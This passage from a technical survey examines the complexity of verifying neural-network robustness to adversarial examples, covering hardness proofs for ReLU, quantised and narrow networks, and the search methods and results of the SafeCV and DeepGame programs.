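With random moves, the length of the numbers also matters. If every probability has 32 binary digits, the probability of a sequence of 100 random moves has at most 3,200 binary digits, which fit in 400 bytes. After exponentially many moves, the numbers can become exponentially long. Balaji and colleagues point out that a value may halve at every step, so even a program that stores only a few values at a time can need more than polynomial memory.

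If the number of moves is unlimited, a program can build the explicit game and solve it in time polynomial in the game's size. That time is exponential in the length of the original input, so the opponent and chance versions are in EXPTIME.

| Player II | Explicit game | Network and image, polynomial depth | Network and image, unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | P | NP | NP |
| Opponent | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
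| Chance | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME |

The two game papers state only the results for the explicit game. In the other two columns, the results for a cooperator and an opponent come from the arguments above, which use standard techniques. For chance, Littman and colleagues report the same limits for a broad family of planning problems that includes the image game, provided the probabilities have at most polynomially many digits.

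### Whether known hardness results carry over

The limits in the table are also lower limits for planning problems with chance in general. Littman and colleagues cite their own earlier proofs that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is PSPACE-complete at polynomial depth and EXPTIME-complete without a depth limit. In the 1980s, Christos Papadimitriou proved PSPACE-completeness for what he called games against nature. In these games, the variables of a logical formula are set alternately by a player and by coin tosses, and the player tries to make the formula true.

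The image game is a special case of such planning problems, so it can't be harder than they are, but it could be easier. Proofs of EXPTIME-hardness typically use moves that simulate a computer, which requires actions whose effects depend on the rest of the state. In the image game, a move adds or subtracts τ regardless of the other pixels, and the network's only effect is on when play stops. The general theorems therefore don't settle whether any version of the image game is EXPTIME-hard.

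PSPACE-hardness does carry over to the 2017 game with an opponent if the rules forbid reversals. The argument below is a sketch based on a standard result, not a published theorem about image games. In the standard result, two opposed players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and deciding whether the player who wants the formula to be true can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

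To translate the formula game into an image game, create two features for each round, one for each value that player I can give its variable. Each feature has three grey-scale pixels. Player II changes one of them to make its own variable true, another to make it false, and the third to accuse player I of taking the rounds out of order. A network of polynomial size can put an image in the target class in exactly two cases:

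- Every round has exactly one changed pixel, none of them is an accusation, and the formula is true.
- Some accusation is false, meaning that it is the only change in its round and no later round has any changes.

If player I takes the rounds in order, any accusation is false and gives player I the win immediately, so player II has to set its variables. If player I skips a round to see more of player II's choices first, it must eventually return to that round, and player II can then make a true accusation, which permanently keeps the image out of the target class. If player I uses a round twice, player II can change a second pixel there, with the same effect. Player I can therefore force an adversarial example exactly when it can win the formula game.

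This makes the opponent version without reversals PSPACE-complete at polynomial depth. The sketch doesn't cover a random player II, which may fail to make an accusation when one is needed. The sketch also uses a network built for the purpose, so it rules out a polynomial-time method that works for all networks, unless P equals PSPACE, but doesn't show that networks trained on photographs are equally difficult.

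## Complexity measured by the size of the network and the image

The theorems below concern the network itself, without the game and usually without the grid. Most are about ReLU networks, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This last step, relu(x) = max(0, x), is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU).

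The standard problem is reachability. An instance consists of a network with rational weights, a list of linear constraints on the network's input, and another list on its output. The question is whether some input satisfies the first list while the network's output satisfies the second. An L∞ robustness check fits this format. If a pixel is originally 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, the constraints on its new value x are x ≥ 0.4 and x ≤ 0.6. The output constraint is that a rival class scores at least as high as the original class. A ten-class classifier needs nine such questions, one for each rival. Because x can take any value in its range, the answers also cover the images between grid points.

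### Why finding an adversarial example is NP-complete

Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Wenjie Ruan, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska made a similar claim in 2018, measuring the difficulty by the input dimension. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer treat both as claims and credit the proof to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange.

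One half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, which requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer. For grid images, the adversarial image itself was enough. For real-valued inputs, Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that one would first have to show that some adversarial example can be written with few enough digits.

The proof avoids this by using an activation pattern as the certificate. The pattern has one bit per neuron, 1 if the neuron passes on its total and 0 if it outputs 0. With the pattern fixed, the network's calculation is a set of linear equations. The checker adds the constraints on the input and output, and a condition for each neuron that its total has the sign the pattern specifies. Linear programming then determines in polynomial time whether any input satisfies all of these equations and constraints. A network with 10,000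 neurons has up to 2^10,000 patterns, but the certificate is only one of them and takes 1.25 kB.

The other half shows that reachability is NP-hard, by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three terms, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. This problem is NP-complete. The translation gives the network one input dimension per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds the formula out of neurons:

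- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- A clause becomes relu(s) − relu(s − 1), where s is the sum of its three terms. This equals s until s reaches 1 and stays at 1 from there on.
- The whole formula becomes relu(c − (m − 1)), where c is the sum of the m clause values. The result is 1 if every clause has the value 1, and less otherwise.

This translation would fail if inputs could be fractions. If every variable is ½, every term is ½, every clause adds up to 1.5, and the output is 1 for any formula. The proof therefore adds a small test for each variable, which gives 0 only if the variable is 0 or 1. One such test is relu(½ − relu(½ − x) − relu(x − ½)), which is positive whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1. The output constraints then require the formula's value to be 1 and every test to be 0.

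Wurm's encoding doesn't need the tests. A variable counts as true to the degree 2·relu(x − ½) and as false to the degree 2·relu(½ − x), so at least one of these is always 0. The network caps each clause's value at 1 and adds up the m values. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding black-and-white image gives a total of m. If no assignment does, every image leaves at least one clause at 0, so the total is at most m − 1.

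This network becomes a robustness question if the original image is mid-grey all over, the L∞ budget is ½, class A has a fixed score of m − ½, and class B's score is the total from the clauses. The original belongs to class A because its total is 0, and an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The argument also works for a smaller budget, such as 8/255, if the first layer magnifies every change about 16 times to cover the same range.

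### Why proving robustness is coNP-complete

Asking whether a network is robust is the reverse of asking whether it has an adversarial example. Wurm proves that deciding L∞ robustness for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. One activation pattern is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but unless NP = coNP, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness.

Wurm extends the hardness result to the other distances from L1 to L∞, including L2, by adding layers that map the perturbed images back into a smaller region. Wurm's proof of membership in coNP covers L1 and L∞ but not L2, because it needs the budget to be expressed as linear constraints on the input. Wurm suggests that the problem may become much harder under L2.

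For classification, that seems too pessimistic. Once the certificate fixes the activation pattern, the adversarial inputs that fit it form a convex region with flat sides, and the checker only has to find the point in that region nearest to the original input. This is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time. L0 is not an obstacle either, since the certificate can list the dimensions that change.

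### How much of the difficulty comes from the input dimension

The 3-SAT translation needs one input dimension for every variable, so it doesn't show that verification is hard for a network with only a few inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* presents an algorithm that verifies networks with one hidden layer in time polynomial in the number of neurons, for any fixed input dimension.

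The algorithm works because each hidden neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary. With two inputs, the boundaries are straight lines, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. The network is linear in each region, so verification takes at most 5,051 linear programs, even though 100 neurons have about 10^30 conceivable activation patterns. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the input dimension. For a 784-dimensional MNIST image and 1,000 hidden neurons, the upper limit is about 10^301 regions, practically the same as the number of activation patterns.

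*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to deeper networks. Its notation conflicts with the notation used so far. In the paper, d is the input dimension, not the perturbation budget as before, and n is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, not the input dimension. The number of hidden layers plus the output layer is ℓ, and N is the number of bits needed to write down the problem. The rest of this discussion of the input dimension uses the paper's notation.

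The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer. The n neurons of the first hidden layer cut the d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d regions. Within each region, the second layer's neurons also switch along flat boundaries, which cut it into at most about n^d smaller regions. Later layers do the same, so after ℓ − 1 hidden layers there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. The algorithm solves one linear program per region and output constraint, so its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d)·poly(N), where poly(N) is a polynomial in N. For two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the first factor is 100^4, or 100 million.

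Whether a better algorithm could keep d out of the exponent of n is a question for parameterised complexity theory. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·poly(N), where f may grow very fast but the degree of the polynomial doesn't depend on d. The difference is large even for small d. With d = 10 and N = 1,000,000, 2^d·N² is about 10^15 steps, while N^d is 10^60.

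Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely. They study positivity, the question of whether any input makes the network's single output positive. For networks with one hidden layer, positivity is W[1]-hard in the input dimension. Researchers believe that some problems in the class W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable, much as they believe that some problems in NP are outside P. The result settled an open problem posed in 2025.

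### The reduction from multicoloured clique

The proof starts from a graph in which each vertex has one of k colours. The multicoloured clique problem is to decide whether one can pick a vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. The network has one input per colour, whose value determines which vertex to pick. Each vertex has a number, and these numbers form a Sidon set, meaning that no two pairs have the same sum.

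For example, suppose there are two red vertices with the numbers 1 and 2, two green ones with 4 and 8, and two blue ones with 13 and 21. The network adds up two sorts of function:

- For each colour, a function of one input that peaks at 1 on every vertex number of that colour and drops to 0 within a distance of 1/8.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of two inputs that peaks at 1 on the sum for every edge and drops to 0 within a distance of 1/4.

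Three colours give three functions of each sort, so the total can't exceed 6. If edges join the vertices 2, 4 and 21 to one another, the input (2, 4, 21) gives a total of 6, because the sums 6, 23 and 25 all belong to edges. The total can exceed 5 only if all six functions are positive, which requires each input to be close to a vertex number and each sum to be close to that of an edge. These values identify the three vertices, so the total never exceeds 5 if the graph has no suitable triple. Subtracting 5 from the output therefore reduces the clique problem to checking whether the output can be positive.

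The network needs only k input dimensions however large the graph is, whereas the 3-SAT translation needs more dimensions for a longer formula. Known limits on how fast cliques can be found therefore also limit how fast positivity can be decided, in terms of the input dimension d. These limits rest on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held but unproven assumption that the time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it is true, no algorithm decides positivity in time ρ(d)·N^o(d), where ρ is any function and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d.

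Listing the linear regions is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to the input dimension. Froese and colleagues also prove that for a fixed input dimension, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of layers. Even with a single input, positivity is NP-hard if the network can be arbitrarily deep.

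The conclusion also holds for robustness, although positivity considers all real inputs and not only those near an image. The same network works when inputs are restricted to a box that contains all the vertex numbers and whose centre lies away from them. Rescaling the box to [0, 1]^d gives an L∞ robustness question about the image at its centre.

The same paper also reports that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. This affects the choice of grid, because the step size depends on that constant. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can find a step within a factor of ten of the largest admissible one for every network.

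### What this means for images and trained networks

For image-sized inputs, the formula n^((ℓ−1)d) gives no useful limit. It allows an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons up to 100^1568 regions, or 10^3136. But 200 neurons have only 2^200 activation patterns, about 10^60, and each pattern corresponds to at most one region. The formula is informative for networks with few inputs and many neurons, such as some controllers for simple machines. In a classifier with thousands of inputs, the number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive usually gives a tighter limit on the work.

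The W[1]-hardness result also does not apply to images from ordinary files. A budget of 8/255 allows at most 17^d grid images, so listing them takes at most 17^d runs of the network. The running time is a function of d multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size, which makes exhaustive listing fixed-parameter tractable by definition. This is no help in practice, because 17^d is about 10^3780 for a CIFAR-10 image.

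All these hardness proofs use networks built so that their weights encode a formula or a graph, rather than networks trained on photographs. The theorems also describe how the required time grows with the size of the problem, so they do not give the time needed for a particular network and photograph.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, also acknowledge that worst-case analysis doesn't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. They identify the number of unstable neurons as what matters most in practice. A neuron is unstable if its total input is positive for some images within the budget and negative for others. If a verifier can show that all but 20 neurons are stable, at most 2^20 activation patterns remain, so about a million linear programs are enough for each rival class. With 200 unstable neurons, trying every pattern is infeasible. A small budget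 generally leaves fewer unstable neurons than a large one, so the same network may be easy to verify at 1/255 and infeasible to verify at 8/255.

### Quantised networks

The theorems so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits. A quantised network stores its weights and does its calculations with these rounded numbers. Alsmann and colleagues note that a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs, which would make the verification unsound.

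A 2021 paper by Thomas Henzinger and others proved that a verification problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the rise from NP to PSPACE to the paper's richer specification language, and they describe the idea that quantisation causes it as a widespread misunderstanding. The paper allowed bit-vector specifications, which can refer to the individual bits of a number. Such a specification can require, for example, that the last bit of one score equals the last bit of another, which no list of linear constraints can express in general.

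If the network is already quantised, reachability is NP-complete with either linear or bit-vector specifications. Membership in NP is easier to show than for exact arithmetic, because an input has a fixed number of bits and can serve as the certificate. Hardness follows from the translation from 3-SAT, which needs no weights more complicated than 0, ½ and 1.

PSPACE-hardness also requires the network to be given with exact weights and the number of bits to be specified separately. A bit count of 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the numbers used are then a million bits long. The network's inputs can therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, which makes them too long to serve as short certificates. Alsmann and colleagues prove that this version is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic, where the binary point stays in one place. For general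 floating-point arithmetic, they leave a gap between PSPACE-hardness and a much higher upper bound.

They also state that with linear specifications the problem stays NP-complete even if the bit-width is given as a separate binary number. That proof is less secure because it assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time. Writing 1/3 to a million binary places takes a million steps, which is exponential in the 20 binary digits needed to give the bit-width.

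In an ordinary robustness check on a quantised classifier, the L∞ budget and the comparison of scores are linear, and the hardware fixes the number of bits. Finding an adversarial example is therefore NP-complete, as it is with exact arithmetic.

### Narrow networks

The hard networks described so far are wide, with at least one neuron for each variable or vertex. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, ask whether verification becomes easier when each layer has only a few neurons but the number of layers is unlimited. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the network's function never changes direction and has few pieces. With four neurons per layer, verification is NP-complete, even for a network with a single input between 0 and 1.

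The proof encodes all the variables of a 3-SAT formula in that one input, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. A leading 1 puts the input between 0.25 and 0.5 and a leading 3 puts it between 0.75 and 1, which leaves a gap in which the network's output can climb gradually. Binary would leave no such gap. To read the first binary digit, the output would have to jump from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a ReLU network's output can't jump.

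Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode an assignment of true and false to the variables, and the network must not accept them as solutions. To exclude them, a subnetwork two neurons wide outputs 0 only very close to one of the 2^v valid encodings for v variables. A fourth neuron in each layer carries this error signal to the end of the network. If the inputs are restricted to valid encodings, three neurons per layer are enough for NP-completeness. For arbitrary real inputs, the complexity at widths 2 and 3 is still open.

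This result depends on very precise inputs. Encoding 1,000 variables takes 2,000 binary digits, whereas an 8-bit input has only 256 possible values, all of which a program can try. For classifiers that receive ordinary image files, the difficulty must come from the number of input dimensions.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves NP-completeness at width 4 by another route, for networks with four inputs. A robustness proof must cover all inputs in a region, and that version of the question is coNP-complete. The construction simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Three numbers hold the machine's memory, its current state and some working space. The fourth turns positive if the machine reads an invalid digit, and it then never returns to 0.

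The paper also analyzes a network that runs repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input. The problem is to decide whether the values enter a particular region within T runs. This is NP-complete if T is written as tally marks and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, where NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time. With no limit on the number of runs, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. These harder versions matter for a controller whose actions change what it receives next. An image classifier runs once per image, so only the NP and coNP results apply to it.

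### Probability questions, PP and #P

Two other classes apply when the question is how likely a misclassification is, instead of whether one exists. Problems in #P (pronounced "sharp P") involve counting certificates, which for an image classifier could be the adversarial grid images within the budget. Problems in PP (probabilistic polynomial time) only require deciding whether the count exceeds a threshold, which in the basic definition is half of all the possibilities. PP contains both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE.

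*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines a version of robustness that tolerates some failures. A network is ε-weakened robust at an image if it correctly classifies more than a fraction 1 − ε of the perturbed images within the budget. Here ε is the tolerated share of failures, not the error of an approximation. In the earlier example with 10^12 perturbed images and a single adversarial one, the network isn't robust, but it is ε-weakened robust for ε = 0.01.

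They prove that deciding this property is PP-complete. A problem is in PP if some fast randomised algorithm is more likely to output "yes" than "no" exactly when the correct answer is "yes". For ε = ½, the algorithm can draw one perturbed image at random, run the network and output "yes" if the classification is correct. For ε = 0.01, it can first toss a weighted coin and output "no" about 49.5% of the time without running the network. Otherwise, it draws an image as before. The overall chance of a "yes" then exceeds one half exactly when the network classifies more than 99% of the images correctly.

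Such an algorithm can be almost useless in practice because its advantage over a coin toss may be tiny. If the number of correctly classified images exceeds the threshold by one in 10^3780, no feasible number of repetitions would reveal the difference.

To prove hardness, Huang and colleagues reduce from the problem of deciding whether at least half of all truth assignments satisfy a formula. They translate the formula into a ReLU network much as in the NP-hardness proof, and set the tolerance ε to ½. This is far looser than any practical standard, but the result extends to stricter ones. One can add three black-or-white pixels and let the network misclassify an image only if all three are white, which divides the proportion of failures by eight and lowers the threshold from ½ to 1/16. Adding more pixels lowers it further.

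Finding the exact proportion is #P-hard. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result for ordinary networks to a 2023 paper by Luca Marzari and others. They extend it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence of inputs and keep an internal memory. There, the quantity to compute is the volume of memory states that would lead to an undesired action. According to *Fractal Gadgets*, even for networks of width 3, counting the valid encodings for which the output is 0 is #P-complete, and deciding whether they make up more than half is PP-complete. It is open whether either result holds for arbitrary real inputs.

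PP and #P are closer in power than their definitions suggest. A program with a fast method for threshold questions could find an exact count by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. For the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it would need about 12,560 questions, because the number of grid images has about that many binary digits. Huang and colleagues write that PP is contained in #P, but this wording is loose because PP consists of yes-or-no questions and #P of counting problems.

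Under the usual assumptions, these results rule out fast exact answers in the worst case. Estimating the proportion from random samples may still be possible, because an estimate only has to be close to the true value with high probability.

The table lists the main results. "Network and image" means that the input size is the total length of the descriptions of the network, the original image and the budget. The last column gives a complexity class that readers might wrongly assign to the problem.

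| Problem | Measure of the input | Class | Source | Class that does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an adversarial example exist? (ReLU, L∞) | Network and image | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange; Wurm | P, which requires the whole game as input |
| Is the network robust? (ReLU, L∞) | Network and image | coNP-complete | Wurm | NP-complete, which describes the opposite question |
| Reachability with one hidden layer | Number of neurons, for a fixed input dimension | P | *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* | NP-hard, which requires a growing input dimension |
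| Can the output be positive, with one hidden layer? | Network, with the input dimension as parameter | W[1]-hard | Froese and colleagues | Fixed-parameter tractable, which holds for a fixed number of values per dimension |
| Reachability for an already quantised network | Network and specification | NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues | PSPACE-hard, which also requires a separate bit-width |
| Reachability with bit-vector specifications and fixed-point arithmetic | Exact network, specification and bit-width in binary | PSPACE-complete | Henzinger and others (hardness); Alsmann and colleagues (membership) | NP-complete, which holds once the network is quantised |
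| Reachability at width 4, one run | Network and specification | NP-complete | *Fractal Gadgets*; *Iterated Narrow Networks* | NEXP-complete or undecidable, which require repeated runs |
| Reachability at width 4, up to T runs | Network, specification and T in binary | NEXP-complete | *Iterated Narrow Networks* | Undecidable, which requires an unlimited number of runs |
| Does the network classify more than 1 − ε of the perturbed images correctly? | Network, image and ε | PP-complete | Huang and colleagues | coNP-complete, which describes robustness without exceptions |
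| What exact proportion does it misclassify? | Network and image | #P-hard | Marzari and others (2023), as cited by Marzari and Marchesini | PP, which contains only yes-or-no questions |

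## Searching part of the game tree with bounds on the answer

Both teams searched only part of the game tree. Wicker and colleagues' program, SafeCV, explores a small part of it and keeps the nearest adversarial example it finds. The distance to that image is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. Wu and colleagues' program, DeepGame, also computes a lower bound, a distance within which the search has ruled out adversarial grid images. The user can stop DeepGame at any time and read both bounds. Running it longer can narrow the gap between them but never widens it.

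### Monte Carlo tree search and the upper bound

Both programs look for adversarial examples with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from programs that play Go. It judges a move by playing the game to the end at random many times. SafeCV repeats four steps:

1. Selection: start at the original image and follow the moves with the highest scores until reaching a node without children.
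2. Expansion: add that node's children to the tree, one for each possible move.
3. Simulation: from each new child, play at random until the image reaches the target class or leaves the budget. Player I favours the features that SIFT rates as strongest, and player II draws pixels from around the chosen feature.
4. Back-propagation: add the reward from each play to the total of every node on the path back to the original image, and add one to each node's visit count.

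The score in the selection step is

r̄ + √(2 ln p / c),

where r̄ is the child's average reward, c is the number of visits to the child and p is the number of visits to its parent. The square root is a bonus for neglected moves. Suppose the parent has had 100 visits. A child with 60 visits and an average reward of 0.2 scores 0.59, while a child with 5 visits and an average of 0.1 scores 1.46, so the search tries the neglected child next. This score is called an upper confidence bound, and tree search that always follows the highest one is called UCT.

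DeepGame replaces the average reward with the budget divided by the average distance. It also picks a child at random, with probability proportional to its score, instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

The upper bound is valid whenever the search stops, and it requires no Lipschitz constant, because the program has run the network on the image it reports and confirmed that the class changes. Until a play reaches the target class, however, the program has only the distances at which plays exceeded the budget. These are slightly above d and do not show where the nearest adversarial example is.

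SafeCV also commits to moves as it searches, making the best child the new starting point after a set time and dropping the other branches. In its experiments, a move sets a pixel to its upper or lower limit, so the program cannot restore a grey pixel to its original value. A poor early choice therefore stays in every image the program examines afterwards.

### A* search and the lower bound

Random play can miss an adversarial example, so it cannot give a lower bound. For that, DeepGame uses A*, a search method that always expands the image with the lowest optimistic estimate. The estimate for a perturbed image is its distance from the original plus

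g / (ħ_A + ħ_B),

where g is the confidence margin at the perturbed image and the denominator is the sum of the two Lipschitz constants from the grid condition. This second term, the heuristic, is a distance within which the class cannot change. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the distance still to go, and this one never does if the constants are correct.

In the two-pixel example, the class changes when x1 + 2·x2 reaches 3, so the shortfall from 3 can serve as the margin. One step changes the shortfall by at most 2, so under L1 the heuristic is half the shortfall.

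| Image | L1 distance | Heuristic | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1,1), adversarial | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,2), adversarial | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The search expands the original and then (0,1), which has the lower estimate of the two new images. This produces two adversarial examples at distance 2. No unexpanded image has an estimate below 2, so the search stops with the exact answer and never generates (2,0).

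If the search stops early, the lowest estimate among the waiting images is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial grid image. Some shortest route to that adversarial image must pass through a waiting image, whose estimate is no higher than the route's length. In the example, the bound is 1.5 after one expansion.

This argument requires distances that add up along the route, as L1 distances do but L2 distances do not. Under L2, the lowest estimate can therefore exceed the true answer. In the same example, the L2 constant is √5, so the estimate for (0,1) is 1 + 1/√5, or 1.447. That is the lowest estimate after one expansion, but the adversarial image (1,1) is only √2, or 1.414, from the original.

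Wu and colleagues report a simpler bound, the distance from the original image to the deepest level the search has completed. They say that all images on a level are equally far from the original, but this too holds only for L1, and only if no move undoes another. Under L2, two steps on one pixel give a distance of 2τ, while one step on each of two pixels gives √2·τ. A safe rule for L2 is that once the search has checked every sequence of up to k moves, the nearest unchecked grid image is at least √(k + 1)·τ away. Under L∞ the rule is almost useless, because brightening all n dimensions by one step takes n moves but gives a distance of only τ, so the bound stays at τ until the search is n moves deep.

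For real-valued inputs, the lower bound must also allow for images between grid points. In L2, an image can lie up to 14τ from the nearest grid image on MNIST. If the step satisfies the Lipschitz condition, one run of the network on the original proves a radius of 14τ safe. The level-by-level bound, after subtracting 14τ, exceeds that radius only when the search is 784 moves deep. For 8-bit images and a step of 1/255, nothing needs to be subtracted, but completing the levels still takes a lot of computation. An MNIST image has between 784 and 1,568 neighbours one step away, depending on how many of its pixels are at their minimum or maximum value. The search has to expand all of them to complete the second level, and at least 300,000 more images to complete the third.

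A good heuristic helps A* postpone unpromising images, but a loose Lipschitz constant removes most of this advantage. With a margin of 0.5 and constants that sum to 10, the heuristic adds 0.05 to the estimate. If the constants sum to 1,000, it adds only 0.0005, and the search examines the images almost strictly in order of distance.

### Alpha-beta pruning in the opposed game

DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning for the game in which player I tries to keep adversarial examples far away. A* does not suit this game, because the shortest route to an adversarial example may run through a feature that player I will never pick. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for games such as chess, computes the tree's value by taking a maximum where player I moves and a minimum where player II moves, and it skips branches that cannot affect the result.

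Suppose player I can keep adversarial examples at least 0.5 away by always picking feature A. The program then checks feature B and finds that one of player II's replies produces an adversarial example at distance 0.4. Player I will therefore not pick B, so the program can skip player II's other replies to B.

An unfinished search can give a valid lower bound because player I needs only one feature with no nearby adversarial examples. If the program has checked every grid image within 0.5 that changes only feature A and found no adversarial example, the value of the game is at least 0.5, whatever the other features contain. A partly checked feature gives no such bound, since one of its unchecked images might be adversarial.

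An upper bound requires player II to have an answer to every feature player I might pick. A random play does not in general provide one, because player I may choose badly in it, although Wu and colleagues argue that random plays bound this game from above just as they bound the cooperative one. Suppose that, under L1, a change of 0.5 to feature A always causes misclassification, while changing feature B alone is safe up to a distance of 2. Player I can guarantee a distance of at least 2 by always picking B. A random play that changes B by 0.1 and then A by 0.5 ends at 0.6, and the tree search would record 0.6 as an upper bound even though the game's value is at least 2. The reported experiments avoid this error by searching each feature separately and taking the largest of the resulting distances.

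Pruning saves a great deal of work but leaves far too much of the tree to search. Suppose 1,000 pixels fall into ten features of 100 pixels each, each pixel can change in only one direction, and the game lasts 20 rounds. The tree then has 10^60 complete sequences. Even if the program happens to try the best moves first, it has to check every series of replies to player I's best strategy, and there are 100^20, or 10^40, of them.

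### What the programs found in 2017 and 2018

Wicker and colleagues compared SafeCV's one-minute averages, 14.1 dimensions on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10, with published figures for two other attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the network's gradients to look for small changes, averaged 8.5 dimensions on MNIST and 5.8 pixels on CIFAR-10. It clearly did better than SafeCV on MNIST, but the different units make it unclear which did better on CIFAR-10. Both did better than JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels first and needed between 17 and 25 dimensions.

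A year later, Wu and colleagues ran several programs on the same images, with a limit of ten minutes per image, and counted pixels for every program. Wenjie Ruan and others developed L0-TRE, another program that computes bounds on robustness.

| Program | MNIST, pixels changed | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, pixels changed | CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
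| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |

By this count SafeCV did much worse than the Carlini-Wagner attack on both datasets. DeepGame had the lowest average on MNIST, but for this test it used A* with an inflated heuristic. Inflating the heuristic steers the search towards likely adversarial examples, but it may make the estimates too high, so these runs gave no lower bounds.

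The search was quickest on the traffic-light network. SafeCV took 0.3 seconds per picture and changed 4.85 of the 37,632 dimensions on average. It also made the network classify as green all 500 pictures that it had previously classified otherwise, changing an average of 3.23 dimensions. In some pictures it found a one-pixel change within eight simulations. If distance is measured by the number of changed pixels, no smaller change is possible, so such a result is exact.

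The two bounds were much further apart in the experiments that computed both. For an MNIST image of a 4, DeepGame had an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012 in L2 distance after a few iterations. The upper bound is about the same as switching eight pixels from black to white. The lower bound corresponds to changing one pixel by three of its 256 brightness levels, or nine pixels by one level each. Even so, an L2 radius of 0.012 can contain about 10^23 perturbed 8-bit images, far too many to run through the network separately, so a proof that covers them all has to rely on the Lipschitz constant, which the paper assumes is known.

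Narrowing the gap was slow. An MCTS iteration typically took minutes. An A* iteration also took minutes at first, but could take hours once the tree had grown.

To test how the method scales, Wu and colleagues divided the same MNIST image into ten features and let the search change from two to ten of them. Each run had 10 iterations of MCTS and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as they added features. The true safe radius cannot rise when more features are available, because every adversarial example that changes only the earlier features is still allowed, so any rise in the upper bound came from the limited search.

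For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, DeepGame computed bounds for the opposed game. The upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75 over three iterations, and the lower bound was 0.48. So beyond an L2 distance of 1.75 each of the ten features contains an adversarial example, while at 0.48 at least one feature is still safe on the grid. These numbers do not bound the ship's maximum safe radius, because an attacker could choose any of the three features in which changing a single dimension was enough to cause misclassification.

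In a similar test on a "speed limit 70" sign, the paper concludes that player I wins because MCTS found a robust feature. That inference is weak because MCTS may have missed an adversarial example, unless it covered every grid image that changes only that feature.

### Why convergence in the limit promises little

Both papers note that MCTS finds the optimal answer once it has expanded the whole tree, which amounts to the exhaustive search it was meant to replace. Both teams concede that this may take a very long time in the worst case.

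In practice the programs can use a rule called 1/ε-convergence, which stops the search after 1/ε iterations without improvement. With ε = 0.05, the search stops after 20 such iterations. This ε does not bound the error, so the distance the program returns can still be far above the true minimum. The VGG16 results with hundreds of changed pixels came from runs of only 20 simulations.

Before the search has covered the tree, UCT can do much worse than trying every sequence in turn. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first published in 2007) gives a simple example. At each of D steps, a player can stop or continue. Stopping at once earns (D − 1)/D, and each further step lowers the reward for stopping by 1/D. Continuing to the end earns 1, the highest reward. Until the search reaches the end, it finds only rewards that shrink as the player continues, so stopping early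 looks better.

For UCT to continue at some step, the bonus for neglected moves has to make up a difference in average reward of at least 1/D. This requires √(2 ln p / c) ≥ 1/D, or

p ≥ e^(c / 2D²).

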